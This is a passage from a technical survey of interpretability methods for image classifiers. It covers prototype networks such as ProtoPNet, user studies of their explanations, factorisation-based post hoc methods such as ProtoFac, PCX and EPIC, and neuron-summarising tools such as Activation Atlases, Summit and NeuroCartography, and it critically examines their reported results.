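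Specially crafted noise can mislead most image classifiers, so this experiment reveals little about ordinary photographs. The other experiment involved something that could easily happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, as if the data had come from two sources. The compression is barely visible, but the networks learned to rely on it:

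| Convolutional layers | Accuracy, same species compressed | Accuracy, nothing compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Similarity scores fell sharply when the compression was absent, and different prototypes often ranked highest. The explanations had shown only patches of birds. They were faithful in a narrow sense, since those patches were the closest matches, but a person looking at them would have attributed the matches to plumage rather than compression. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, brought accuracy to between 74% and 78% on both compressed and uncompressed images and made the scores steadier, but did not remove the problem completely.

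Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution but accept that ProtoPNet's decisions usually make sense to people. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor may not notice an absurd match.

### Tests with people

The early papers on prototype networks supported their claims about interpretability mostly with selected examples. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested with nearly 1,000 participants whether explanations help people judge a classifier's predictions. They compared two heat-map methods with ProtoPNet and ProtoPNet's successor ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, an image takes one branch if the node's prototype is present and the other if it is absent.

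Some participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in it. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Others saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers left out the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

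These figures are not specific to prototypes. For the two prototype networks, participants also judged how well prototypes matched image regions, and their judgements often differed from the similarity the network computed. They still liked having explanations, and wanted a model to be between 6.2% and 10.9% more accurate before they would give them up.

The studies had to simplify what participants saw. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction includes ten prototypes, their source photographs, heat maps, similarity scores and weights, but participants saw mainly the matching patches. The ProtoTree for birds had 511 decision nodes, which people in pilot studies found overwhelming, so participants made only the last two decisions.

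Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) objected in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class departs from how these networks reach a decision. That is true, although the scores would mainly have shown which class the network favoured, not whether that class was correct. They also considered fine-grained ratings unreliable because people interpret the points on a scale differently. In their own study, they asked people to choose the better of two prototypes.

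The rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around its prototypes can also be misleading. Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the network had responded to the background but the rectangle included part of the object as well, which made the prototype look more sensible than it was. They replaced the rectangles with outlines of the strongly activated area.

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, tested prototypes with a game of "Guess who?". Fifteen people saw the prototypes for a class and chose the class from ten options, such as "snowmobile" and "toaster". They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ProtoTree, because many classes share the prototypes near the top of its tree.

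One recognisable patch can be enough to tell a snowmobile from a toaster, so the 98% is less impressive than it looks. When the same people judged prototypes one at a time, they gave full marks for usefulness in identifying the class to only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's. Many were redundant or showed background. In a separate bird network, five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed the neck.

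Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also generated scenes of simple shapes to test whether such flaws came from the clutter of real photographs. In one set, each of three classes contained two shapes that appeared in no other class. ProtoPNet had two prototypes per class, but both represented similar patches instead of covering one shape each. One shape was enough to identify the class, so training did not push the network to represent the other. A prototype network can therefore be accurate even when its prototypes omit distinguishing features that a person would mention.

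### More pictures, steadier prototypes

A single patch is ambiguous even when the match is sensible, because a red throat could matter for its colour, shape or texture. An early response, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), adds estimates of how much such characteristics matter to each of ProtoPNet's prototypes.

In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed showing several patches per prototype. In their method, ProtoConcepts, each prototype is a ball in activation space with a centre and a radius, and all patches inside the ball get the same similarity score. Any training patch inside the ball can therefore illustrate the prototype equally well, so the projection step is unnecessary. One extra loss term draws patches towards several prototypes of the right class to avoid empty balls, and another keeps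 the balls small.

For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch suggested that the network was responding to the red throat. The patches from ProtoConcepts suggested a broader set of features, including the grey head and the transition to the white breast. The two explanations come from separately trained networks, so one does not prove the other wrong. With one set of convolutional layers, accuracy was about the same, at 77.9% for ProtoConcepts and 78.0% for ProtoPNet.

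Ma and colleagues then showed people explanations for the two most likely classes for each of ten bird photographs and asked which class the network had predicted. People were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, a statistically significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. Showing more pictures can't reveal a cue that is invisible in all of them, such as the JPEG compression.

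Other successors changed the prototypes themselves. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, so about 200 can replace 2,000. PIPNet trains the network to assign matching patches from two altered versions of each image to the same prototype, which should make prototypes less sensitive to changes in colour or noise. It also keeps the weights in the last layer non-negative.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared these two with ProtoPNet on four datasets, using 22 measures. They counted a prototype as active in an image if its score was more than a tenth of the highest score in that image.

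| Network | Accuracy, birds | Prototypes in use, birds | Active per bird image | Active per image, ten kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 15.6 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 3.4 |
| PIPNet | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 70.8 |

The accuracies were lower partly because the training set-up differed from the original ones. PIPNet was the most accurate on all four datasets, and changes in brightness, noise and compression affected its prototypes the least. On the bird dataset, however, its prototypes covered more background than ProtoPNet's.

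Chen and colleagues had recommended deleting prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes, because these usually show background. When Schlinge and colleagues did so, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, and they concluded that the deleted prototypes had mattered. The evidence is weak because results varied by more than a point between runs and accuracy did not fall on the ten kinds of animal. The remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before, which suggests that the procedure does not reliably find background prototypes.

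A stronger objection is that an explanation usually shows a handful of prototypes, although more than a thousand contributed to ProtoPNet's scores on a typical bird photograph.

### How many prototypes settle a prediction

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked how many similarity scores someone would need to know to be certain of the network's prediction. They illustrated the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

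| Prototype | Weight, emperor | Weight, royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image gets 47 points for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". The second gets 137 and 115, so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin. An explanation that shows only the most similar prototype would show a royal beak with a score of 8 for both images.

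Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every image that fits it gets the same prediction. A list of the top prototypes gives their exact scores and implies that no other prototype scores higher than the last one listed. To check whether the list is sufficient, they set each unlisted score to either zero or the last listed score, whichever favours a rival class more, and see whether the prediction stays the same.

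For the first penguin, the royal beak alone is not sufficient, because the other four scores could be anything up to 8. In the worst case, "emperor" would win by 216 to 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, with its score of 3, makes the list sufficient. Although the neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, listing it means that none of the remaining scores can exceed 3, so "royal" wins by at least 95 to 81.

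In trained ProtoPNets, sufficient lists averaged 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 24.9 for car models and 239.3 for birds. The customary ten would be enough on average only for the digits, so Soria and colleagues regard nearly all of the original explanations as misleading. Their standard is strict, however, because the worst case may combine scores that no real photograph could produce. Shorter lists might be enough in practice.

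Soria and colleagues also tried explanations built from distances between individual patches and prototypes. If a patch is 1 unit from prototype A, and A is 5 units from prototype B, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from B, so one known distance limits many others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this method cut the average length of an explanation from 41.4 to 8.7. For birds, explanations of correct predictions needed about 671 distances, far more than the maximum of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended. Explanations of wrong predictions needed all 98,000 distances, one for every pair of patch and prototype. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length of an explanation could serve as a warning that a prediction is unreliable.

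## Factorising a trained layer into prototypes, from 2020

A prototype network explains only its own predictions, so training one reveals little about an ordinary classifier already in use. Post hoc prototype methods leave the trained network unchanged and look for prototypes in its activations, which again raises the question of whether the network uses those prototypes.

Most of these methods rely on matrix factorisation. The activations of one layer form a table, A, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Factorisation approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

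A ≈ W × H

Each of the k rows of H is a pattern of activations. Each row of W contains the weights that combine those patterns to rebuild one input's activations. With 10,000 images, 500 units and 60 patterns, A has 5 million entries, while H has only 30,000 and W has 600,000.

### Patterns in the activations

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) applied this idea to trained image classifiers in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in W or H, so the patterns can only add to each other. In principal component analysis, an older alternative, positive and negative entries cancel out, which makes individual patterns hard to interpret.

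Their table had a row for every position in every image, so they could turn each column of W back into heat maps showing where a pattern occurred. In photographs of a gymnast, one pattern covered most of the body. Two patterns separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated arms from legs, and a fourth marked the beam. The method worked with as few as five images, and also on pyramids and the Taj Mahal, which were not among the network's classes.

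Collins and colleagues compared the heat maps with body parts that people had outlined. For cows, the overlap scores were 40.5% for heads, 59.5% for necks and torsos and 21.6% for legs, compared with 41.6%, 61.0% and 31.0% for a method designed for this task and trained on outlined parts. The patterns match parts that people recognise, but this comparison does not test whether the classifier uses them.

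Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*, factorised the pixels and all the layers together, so that each image had one set of weights shared across them. In a small trial on handwritten digits, well-trained networks needed more patterns than poorly trained ones. They suggested this difference could help diagnose bad training without labelled data.

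The result of a factorisation depends on the table it starts from. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which grouped the neurons active in a single image, factorising the activations emphasises what the network detected, factorising the gradients emphasises what would change its output, and factorising the attributions (activation times gradient) emphasises what caused the present output. In the earlier photograph with wheel and sky activations of (3, 4), the gradient of the "car" score is (2, 0) and the attributions are (6, 0). A summary of the activations would keep the sky, while a summary of the gradients or attributions would drop it.

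### ProtoFac

Das, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced ProtoFac in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks through Prototype Factorization*. The method factorises activations with two added requirements. Each row of H must be the activation vector of a real example, such as an image patch or a recorded heartbeat, and the rebuilt activations must lead to the same predictions as the originals.

ProtoFac also requires each input's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that people can compare them between inputs. The rebuilt activations are then a weighted average of the prototypes, which limits what ProtoFac can rebuild. Suppose a layer has two units and the prototypes are (4, 0) and (0, 2). Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 rebuild the activations (3, 0.5) exactly. ProtoFac can't rebuild (6, 0), because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. The closest it can get is (4, 0),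 which is 2 away. Ordinary non-negative factorisation could rebuild (6, 0) by giving the first prototype a weight of 1.5.

When activations are weak, a prototype can appear in an explanation just because the weights have to add up to 1. The input (2, 0) contains the first pattern at half strength and none of the second, but the closest match these weights allow is (2.4, 0.8), which gives the second prototype a weight of 0.4. A third prototype near (0, 0) would solve this, though it would not mean much to a reader.

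The method searches for the W and H that minimise

λ_r · (1/n) ‖A − WH‖ + λ_ce · L_ce + λ_c · (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖wᵢ − eⱼ‖,

where n is the number of inputs and the λs set the importance of each term. The first term is the reconstruction error. L_ce, the cross-entropy, is large when the surrogate model gives a low probability to the original network's prediction. The last term measures how far each input's weights, wᵢ, are from the nearest list eⱼ that puts a weight of 1 on a single prototype. For weights of 0.75 and 0.25, that distance is about 0.35. This term favours explanations with few prototypes. If it were strict, each input would have exactly one, and the method would become a form of clustering, which Schwalbe describes as a special case of factorisation.

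The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the chosen layer's activations and the final predictions.
2. Collect candidate prototypes. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, Das and colleagues sampled a fifth of the images in each class and moved a 16-by-16 window across each one in steps of 4 pixels, which gives 25 patches per image. They masked everything outside the window and recorded the layer's activations for each patch.
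3. Fill W and H with random numbers and adjust both by gradient descent to reduce the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Every few passes through the data, and again after the last pass, replace each row of H with the activations of the nearest candidate. Then hold H fixed and adjust W again.
5. Stop when agreement with the original network no longer improves.

The replacement in step 4 is the same kind of projection that ProtoPNet uses, but here the network processed each patch in a picture that was three-quarters blank, unlike anything in its training data. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) raise this objection to another method that runs cut-out regions through a network, in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*. Das and colleagues also tried smaller patches but chose this size because it matched the original network most closely, so a "part" may contain much of an object.

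### Matching the original network

Das and colleagues tested ProtoFac on two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on two networks that classify heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs) into five types. For the ECGs they used whole heartbeats as candidates, since fragments would be harder to interpret. The table compares some of their results with those of ordinary non-negative factorisation (NMF). Within each network, layers listed lower in the table are closer to the output.

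| Network | Layer | Prototypes | Agreement | Loss, ProtoFac | Loss, NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, images | maxpool3 | 60 | 96.10% | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| | maxpool3 | 120 | 98.45% | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| | maxpool5 | 60 | 100.00% | 0.0014 | 0.0243 |
| ResNet50, images | bottleneck14 | 60 | 98.35% | 0.0006 | 0.0056 |
| | bottleneck14 | 120 | 99.15% | 0.0007 | 0.0056 |
| | bottleneck16 | 60 | 99.65% | 0.0007 | 0.0197 |
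| CNN, ECGs | fc1 | 50 | 99.76% | 0.0132 | 0.0231 |
| | fc2 | 50 | 100.00% | 0.0651 | 0.0320 |
| ResNet, ECGs | block1 | 60 | 95.10% | 1.812 | 1.911 |
| | fully connected | 50 | 100.00% | 0.0402 | 0.0654 |

Some of the explanations look sensible. For a picture of a car, the prototypes with the highest weights included one with a wheel and one with a red light. Birds and aeroplanes shared a prototype because their wings had similar shapes.

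For block1 of the ECG ResNet, Das and colleagues report that the surrogate classified 81.21% of heartbeats correctly, the original network classified 98.23% correctly, and the two agreed on 95.10%. If all three figures came from the same heartbeats, the surrogate would have to be right on at least 93.33% of them. Either the figures come from different sets of heartbeats or one of them is wrong.

A more general concern is that ProtoFac appears to use the original network's answer when it finds weights for new inputs. Das and colleagues keep the prototypes fixed and fit the new weights with "a similar algorithm", but they do not mention removing the prediction term from the loss. If the term is still there, high agreement with the network partly shows that ProtoFac can reproduce an answer it already had.

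The two prototypes from before show how this could happen. Suppose the network's "car" score is twice the first activation, and the network predicts "car" when the score is above 1. An input with activations (0.6, 3) scores 1.2, so the network predicts "car". The weights that best rebuild these activations, 0.02 and 0.98, give (0.08, 1.96). This scores only 0.16, so the surrogate does not predict "car". Including the network's prediction in the loss can shift the weights to 0.15 and 0.85. The rebuilt activations are then (0.6, 1.7), which are slightly further from the real ones but score 1.2, so the surrogate also predicts "car".

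A cleaner test would fit the weights to the activations alone and then compare predictions. The comparison with ordinary factorisation, which never uses the predictions, comes closest. In the last layer of the ECG ResNet, the surrogate built from ordinary factorisation was right 96.65% of the time, compared with 98.34% for ProtoFac. In an earlier layer, the figures were 95.02% and 95.94%. The prediction term may account for these differences, but they are small, so most of the performance in those layers seems to come from the activations.

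High agreement is also easier to reach near the output, where the network has already mostly separated the classes, so 100% agreement at maxpool5 is weaker evidence about how the network works than 98.45% at maxpool3. Das and colleagues use this separation to explain why late layers needed fewer prototypes. Boubekki and Clemmensen found a similar pattern in a network trained on 200 bird species. They clustered each class's activations just before the final layer and assigned every new image to the class of the nearest cluster centre. This was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the original network. A version that compared separate image positions in the last block of layers reached 75.2%, but adding the two blocks before it reduced accuracy to 52.8%. Their method replaces the network's classifier, whereas ProtoFac feeds it rebuilt activations, so the results are only loosely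 comparable.

### A baseline that should have done better

Das and colleagues describe ProtoFac's reconstruction losses as comparable to those of ordinary non-negative factorisation and sometimes lower. In the table, ProtoFac's losses are lower in every row except fc2 of the ECG network, and they differ by a factor of 28 at ResNet50's bottleneck16.

This can't mean that ProtoFac reconstructs better. Ordinary factorisation requires only that W and H contain no negative numbers. Every ProtoFac solution meets that condition, so the best ordinary solution with the same number of patterns must be at least as good. The baseline therefore either stopped far from its best solution or used a different calculation of the loss. Its loss was also the same with 60 and 120 patterns, which suggests a problem because doubling the number of patterns should normally reduce the error. Ordinary factorisation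 did better, as expected, in only one row.

The small size of the losses isn't informative either, because the formula divides the square root of the total squared error by the number of inputs. The result therefore shrinks as the dataset grows. If each of 10,000 inputs had an error of 1, the loss would be 0.01. Dividing the error by the size of the original activations would have made the figures easier to judge.

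### Choosing the same patches

To test whether people understood the prototypes, Das and colleagues recruited participants online who were not experts in machine learning. Each saw 20 labelled pictures, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and chose the option they thought best explained the picture and its label. The options were two prototypes that ProtoFac had selected for that picture, two other ProtoFac prototypes, two random patches and "None of them". The prototypes came from VGG19's maxpool3 layer.

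The 52 people who gave complete responses chose one of ProtoFac's two selections for 16.3 of the 20 pictures on average. Picking at random from the seven options would match 2/7 of the time, or for 5.7 pictures, so the result is far above chance.

But the participants never saw how the network behaved. They could match ProtoFac's choice by picking a patch that looked like the labelled object, and any method that picked recognisable patches from the right class could score just as well. The study is evidence that people can understand the explanations, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful to the network. A stronger control would have offered other patches from the same class that had low weights in the explanation.

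A large weight in ProtoFac doesn't show that a prototype matters to the prediction, because the prototype can get that weight for rebuilding a large activation that doesn't affect the prediction, like the sky's in the earlier photograph. Das and colleagues checked that all the prototypes together preserved the prediction, but they did not report removing them one at a time. Later factorisation methods such as CRAFT measure the importance of each concept separately.

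### Typical ways of reaching a prediction

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, started from what contributed to each prediction instead of what was active. In their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a prototype is a typical combination of concepts behind a prediction, not a part of an object. Fraunhofer HHI, the institute behind the method, gives an example in its summary, *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, of a network that distinguishes dogs from cats, in which one prototype corresponds to one breed of dog.

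PCX first explains each training image of a class, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units according to their contributions. Adding up each channel's relevance over all positions gives the image's relevance vector, which has one number per channel. PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors of each class, describing them as overlapping clusters, each with a centre and a spread. Each centre is a prototype, and the training image whose vector is nearest to it illustrates it.

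A user can then compare a new prediction with the nearest prototype. Suppose a flamingo prototype has a relevance of 2 for a "water" channel and 6 for a "red" channel, while a new picture has 5 and 3. The differences are 3 and −3, so this prediction relied more on water and less on redness than is typical for a flamingo. PCX also uses the likelihood of the whole relevance vector under the mixture model to flag unusual predictions.

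Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance vectors with plain activations in three networks, using 20 ImageNet classes. One test removed the channels most relevant to the nearest prototype and measured the effect on the class score. Another assigned new predictions to one of eight related animal classes, where guessing would score 12.5%. A third tried to detect animals from a class outside the set, where guessing would score 50. Higher is better throughout, and each cell gives the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0.

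| Test | Relevance | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Removing top channels | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Assigning to the right class | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Detecting outsiders | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |
| Similarity of prototypes across data subsets | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |

Only the removal test directly examines what the network uses, and there the advantage is modest. Guided Backpropagation, whose output barely changed when weights were randomised in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, scored 12.0, 13.0 and 6.0 when used to calculate relevance, so the removal test does not separate the methods sharply. The large advantage in assigning images to classes may arise partly because relevance scores explain the output for one class and so already contain information about that class, whereas activations are the same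 whichever class is being explained.

PCX was good at finding pictures unlike the training data. For networks trained on birds, it averaged 98.0 on a scale where 50 is chance, compared with 92.0 for the best of three specialised methods. One of those methods, Energy, did slightly better than PCX for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The most useful results may be the faults it exposed in ImageNet. The strongest concept in the prototype for "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole picture. Another cluster of carton pictures had cats in the boxes, and the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". Some prototypes exposed wrong labels, such as tigers among the "tiger cats" and buses among the "passenger cars".

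These cases also show the limits of checking whether a prediction is typical. When the network recognises a carton by its watermark, PCX classes the prediction as typical. In another case, a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset passed as a normal "Windsor tie" because many training pictures of ties were also blurry. Dreyer and colleagues therefore recommend examining the prototypes before using them to validate new predictions.

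PCX treats each channel as one concept, which makes the accounting exact but brings back the problem of channels with several meanings. The clusters are also unreliable when a class has few images. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends the method to networks that outline or locate objects, and evaluates the concepts with deletion and insertion tests.

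### Prototypes that add up exactly

ProtoFac's surrogate only approximates the original network. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) avoids the approximation by splitting the classifier's weights instead of the activations. In many image classifiers, the last layer has one weight vector, v, for each class. The class score is the dot product of v with the activations at each position, averaged over all positions. Splitting v into three vectors that add up to v also splits the score into three contributions, each with its own heat map, and leaves the predictions exactly the same.

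To find vectors that people can interpret, Tan and colleagues first apply non-negative factorisation to the activations of a class's training images. They scale the resulting patterns so that their sum is as close as possible to v. Then they divide the remainder among the patterns in the way that changes the heat maps least.

For example, suppose v is (3, 1, −2) and the patterns are (1, 0, 0) for a head and (0, 1, 0) for a wing. Scaling the patterns gives (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, −2). Splitting this equally produces (3, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). These add up to v, but both now include a negative response to the third unit, which was zero in both original patterns.

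Accuracy depends heavily on the leftover part. With three patterns per class, a ResNet34 on ImageNet was right 16.4% of the time before Tan and colleagues added the leftovers and 75.1% afterwards, the same as the original network. With ten patterns per class, accuracy without them was still only 28.4%. For a transformer with three patterns, adding them raised accuracy from 50.8% to 76.3%. The patterns that look like heads and wings therefore account for only some of what the classifier needs to tell classes apart, especially in the ResNet.

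Tan and colleagues used bird photographs with labelled body parts to test whether the finished prototypes were still recognisable. A prototype is consistent if it responds to the same body part in different images, and stable if it responds to the same place after they add noise to the image. With ResNet34, 62.3% of their prototypes were consistent and 79.5% were stable, compared with 15.1% and 53.8% for ProtoPNet. On each measure, with four of the five sets of convolutional layers, their method beat all six prototype networks it was compared with. Adding the leftovers improved both scores when there were five or ten prototypes per class.

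The contributions add up to the score, so the effect of removing one can be predicted exactly. In one case, the network misclassified an oboe, and setting the contribution of a prototype for long, thin shapes to zero corrected the mistake. But countless other sets of vectors also add up to v, so predicting these effects exactly doesn't show that the network itself treats "head" and "wing" as separate things.

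*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same exactness in another way. It multiplies the activations at every position by an invertible matrix U and undoes this in the last layer with the inverse of U. Each new channel is a mixture of the old ones, and training adjusts U so that where one channel responds most strongly, the others respond little. The five training images with the highest activation for a channel are its prototypes. Bau and colleagues lost most of the labelled channels when they rotated the activation space, whereas Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues look for the transformation that makes the channels easiest to read.

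Borycki and colleagues ran two studies, each with 60 people per dataset. In one, participants saw a picture with an explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 63.7% of the correct predictions on ImageNet but spotted only 44.7% of the wrong ones. For birds, the figures were 61.1% and 29.4%. In the other study, participants saw explanations for the two most likely classes and guessed which one the network had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, compared with 50% by chance. The explanations left every prediction unchanged, but they gave people little help in judging those predictions.

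All these methods need example images, which may be unavailable if the training data are private medical records. *ProDG* (2026) generates synthetic prototypes from the trained network's weights alone, but its prototypes lack the link to real examples that Das and colleagues introduced to keep prototypes understandable.

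## Summaries of neurons that respond alike, 2019 to 2021

Factorisation describes a layer with patterns that can mix all of its units, so it doesn't directly show which neurons respond to dog faces. Inspecting neurons one at a time shows this, but it is slow, and many neurons respond to much the same thing. From 2019, researchers built interactive maps that summarise large numbers of images or neurons at once. Most of these maps rely on how strongly neurons respond, but a strong response may not matter to the prediction, as with the sky in the two-unit network.

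### Averaging over images and classes

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) summarised a layer of InceptionV1 in one picture. They ran the network on a million training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept the activation vector at one random position in each image. They arranged the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when reducing many dimensions to two. Then they laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated an image that would produce roughly that average.

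Each cell also has a label, the class its activations most support, estimated by multiplying activations by gradients. In a middle layer, sand and water occupy separate cells that both support "sandbar", and a later layer combines them in one cell.

The appearance of the atlas depends on the grid size and the UMAP settings. Carter and colleagues also tried clustering algorithms such as k-means, whose cluster centres lie close to activations that the network produces. They preferred the grid partly because its images looked easier to interpret. This choice favours recognisable pictures over a closer match to the activations.

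However, the researchers also tested some of what they saw. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark side seemed to cover both a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the prediction changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended class in about two out of five images, or about half when they chose the best size and corner for each image. They used patches of random noise as a comparison, since any patch might cover up evidence for the original class.

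Carter and colleagues predicted a mistake from the picture and then produced it, which is good evidence that the atlas can reveal features the network uses. The evidence covers only the cells they selected, and they stress that many comparisons suggest no such patch.

A cell in an atlas stands for a combination of neurons. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the individual channels and summarises one class at a time. For every image of a class, the tool takes the highest value in each channel's activation map. In each layer, it then records channels, starting with the most active, until they account for 3% of the layer's total. A channel's importance to the class is the number of images for which the tool recorded it.

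Summit finds connections in a similar way. For each image and each channel, it records the five channels in the previous layer that contribute most to that channel's activation, then counts how often each connection appears. It uses both counts in PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the points in a network by the links between them, to choose which channels to draw. The resulting "attribution graph" shows how features such as "scales" in one layer feed into "hands holding fish" in a later one.

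That example comes from the graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish. The early layers contained many detectors for fingers, hands and people, and the first fish detectors appeared only in a middle layer. Most of the training photographs showed a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which has venomous spines, contained no people. Hohman and colleagues concluded that the network uses people to recognise tench. This is plausible, but hand detectors would also be active on these photographs if the network needed them only for other classes. Removing those channels and measuring the "tench" score would have shown whether the network uses them to recognise tench.

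Summit initially counted five channels as important for many classes, but these channels were highly active whatever the picture showed. One of them responded to the frame of the image. Hohman and colleagues excluded the five channels and recalculated every graph. They also suggested replacing activations with relevance scores, which PCX later used to describe typical predictions. They showed Summit to researchers in industry and government but reported no formal user study.

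### Grouping neurons without comparing every pair

Summit draws each channel separately, even if several respond to dog faces. Park, Das and colleagues (2021), who include three of Summit's four authors, designed a successor, *NeuroCartography*, to group such neurons automatically. Like Summit, it was demonstrated on InceptionV1.

Comparing every pair of neurons takes much more computation as a layer grows. A layer of 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs, and a layer twice as large has about four times as many. NeuroCartography avoids these comparisons by sorting neurons into buckets, first roughly and then more finely.

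The rough sorting groups neurons within a layer that respond most strongly to the same images. For each neuron, NeuroCartography lists the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that produce the highest values anywhere in the neuron's activation map. The similarity of two neurons is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two neurons that share 100 images have a similarity of 100/300, or 0.33.

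**Min-hashing** estimates this similarity without comparing the lists directly. It puts all the images in a random order and finds the first image from each neuron's list. The probability that two neurons have the same first image equals their similarity. Suppose one neuron's list is {A, B, C} and another's is {B, C, D}. Each of the four images is equally likely to come before the other three. The neurons have the same first image when the earliest of the four is B or C, because those two are on both lists. The chance of a match is therefore 2/4, which is also the similarity.

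**Locality-sensitive hashing** uses these matches to form groups. It repeats the random ordering many times and divides the results into b bands of r results each. Within a band, neurons go into the same bucket if all r of their first images match. Two neurons join the same group if they share a bucket in at least one band. If their similarity is s, all r results in a band match with probability s^r, so the chance that they share at least one bucket is

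1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Each neuron goes into only one bucket per band, so the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than the number of pairs.

For the rough sorting, Park and colleagues set r to 3 and b to 2,000. Two neurons with a similarity of 0.1, meaning they share about 36 of the 200 images, then have an 86% chance of joining the same group. Neurons for cars and neurons for roads might therefore end up together, because cars and roads often appear in the same photographs.

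The finer sorting separates such neurons by where in the image they respond. NeuroCartography samples up to 100 of each rough group's top images and marks the positions in each image where a neuron's activation is above zero. The similarity of two neurons is the number of positions marked for both, divided by the number marked for at least one. Network Dissection used the same calculation to compare a neuron with a label. NeuroCartography repeats the hashing with positions instead of images and with much stricter settings (r = 15 and b = 20).

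| Similarity of two neurons | Chance of joining, rough sorting | Chance of joining, finer sorting, one image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 86% | about 0% |
| 0.5 | about 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | about 100% | 9% |
| 0.8 | about 100% | 51% |
| 0.9 | about 100% | 99% |

For example, neurons that respond to curves at different angles shared a group after the rough sorting, but the finer sorting separated them because they respond in different places.

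The finer sorting joins neurons more often than the table indicates, because two neurons need to share a bucket for only one of the sampled images. If their similarity is 0.7 on each of ten images and the random orderings are independent, their chance of joining rises from 9% for one image to 61% for all ten. The threshold is also low, since any activation above zero counts, whereas Network Dissection counted only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations. Two neurons that respond faintly across most of an image could therefore look alike even if their strongest responses were in different places.

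Park and colleagues chose r partly by looking at the results. They settled on middle values because the image patches within each group then looked coherent. That makes sense for a visual tool, but it means they tuned the groups for what people recognise rather than for how the network uses the neurons.

### A map of all the neurons

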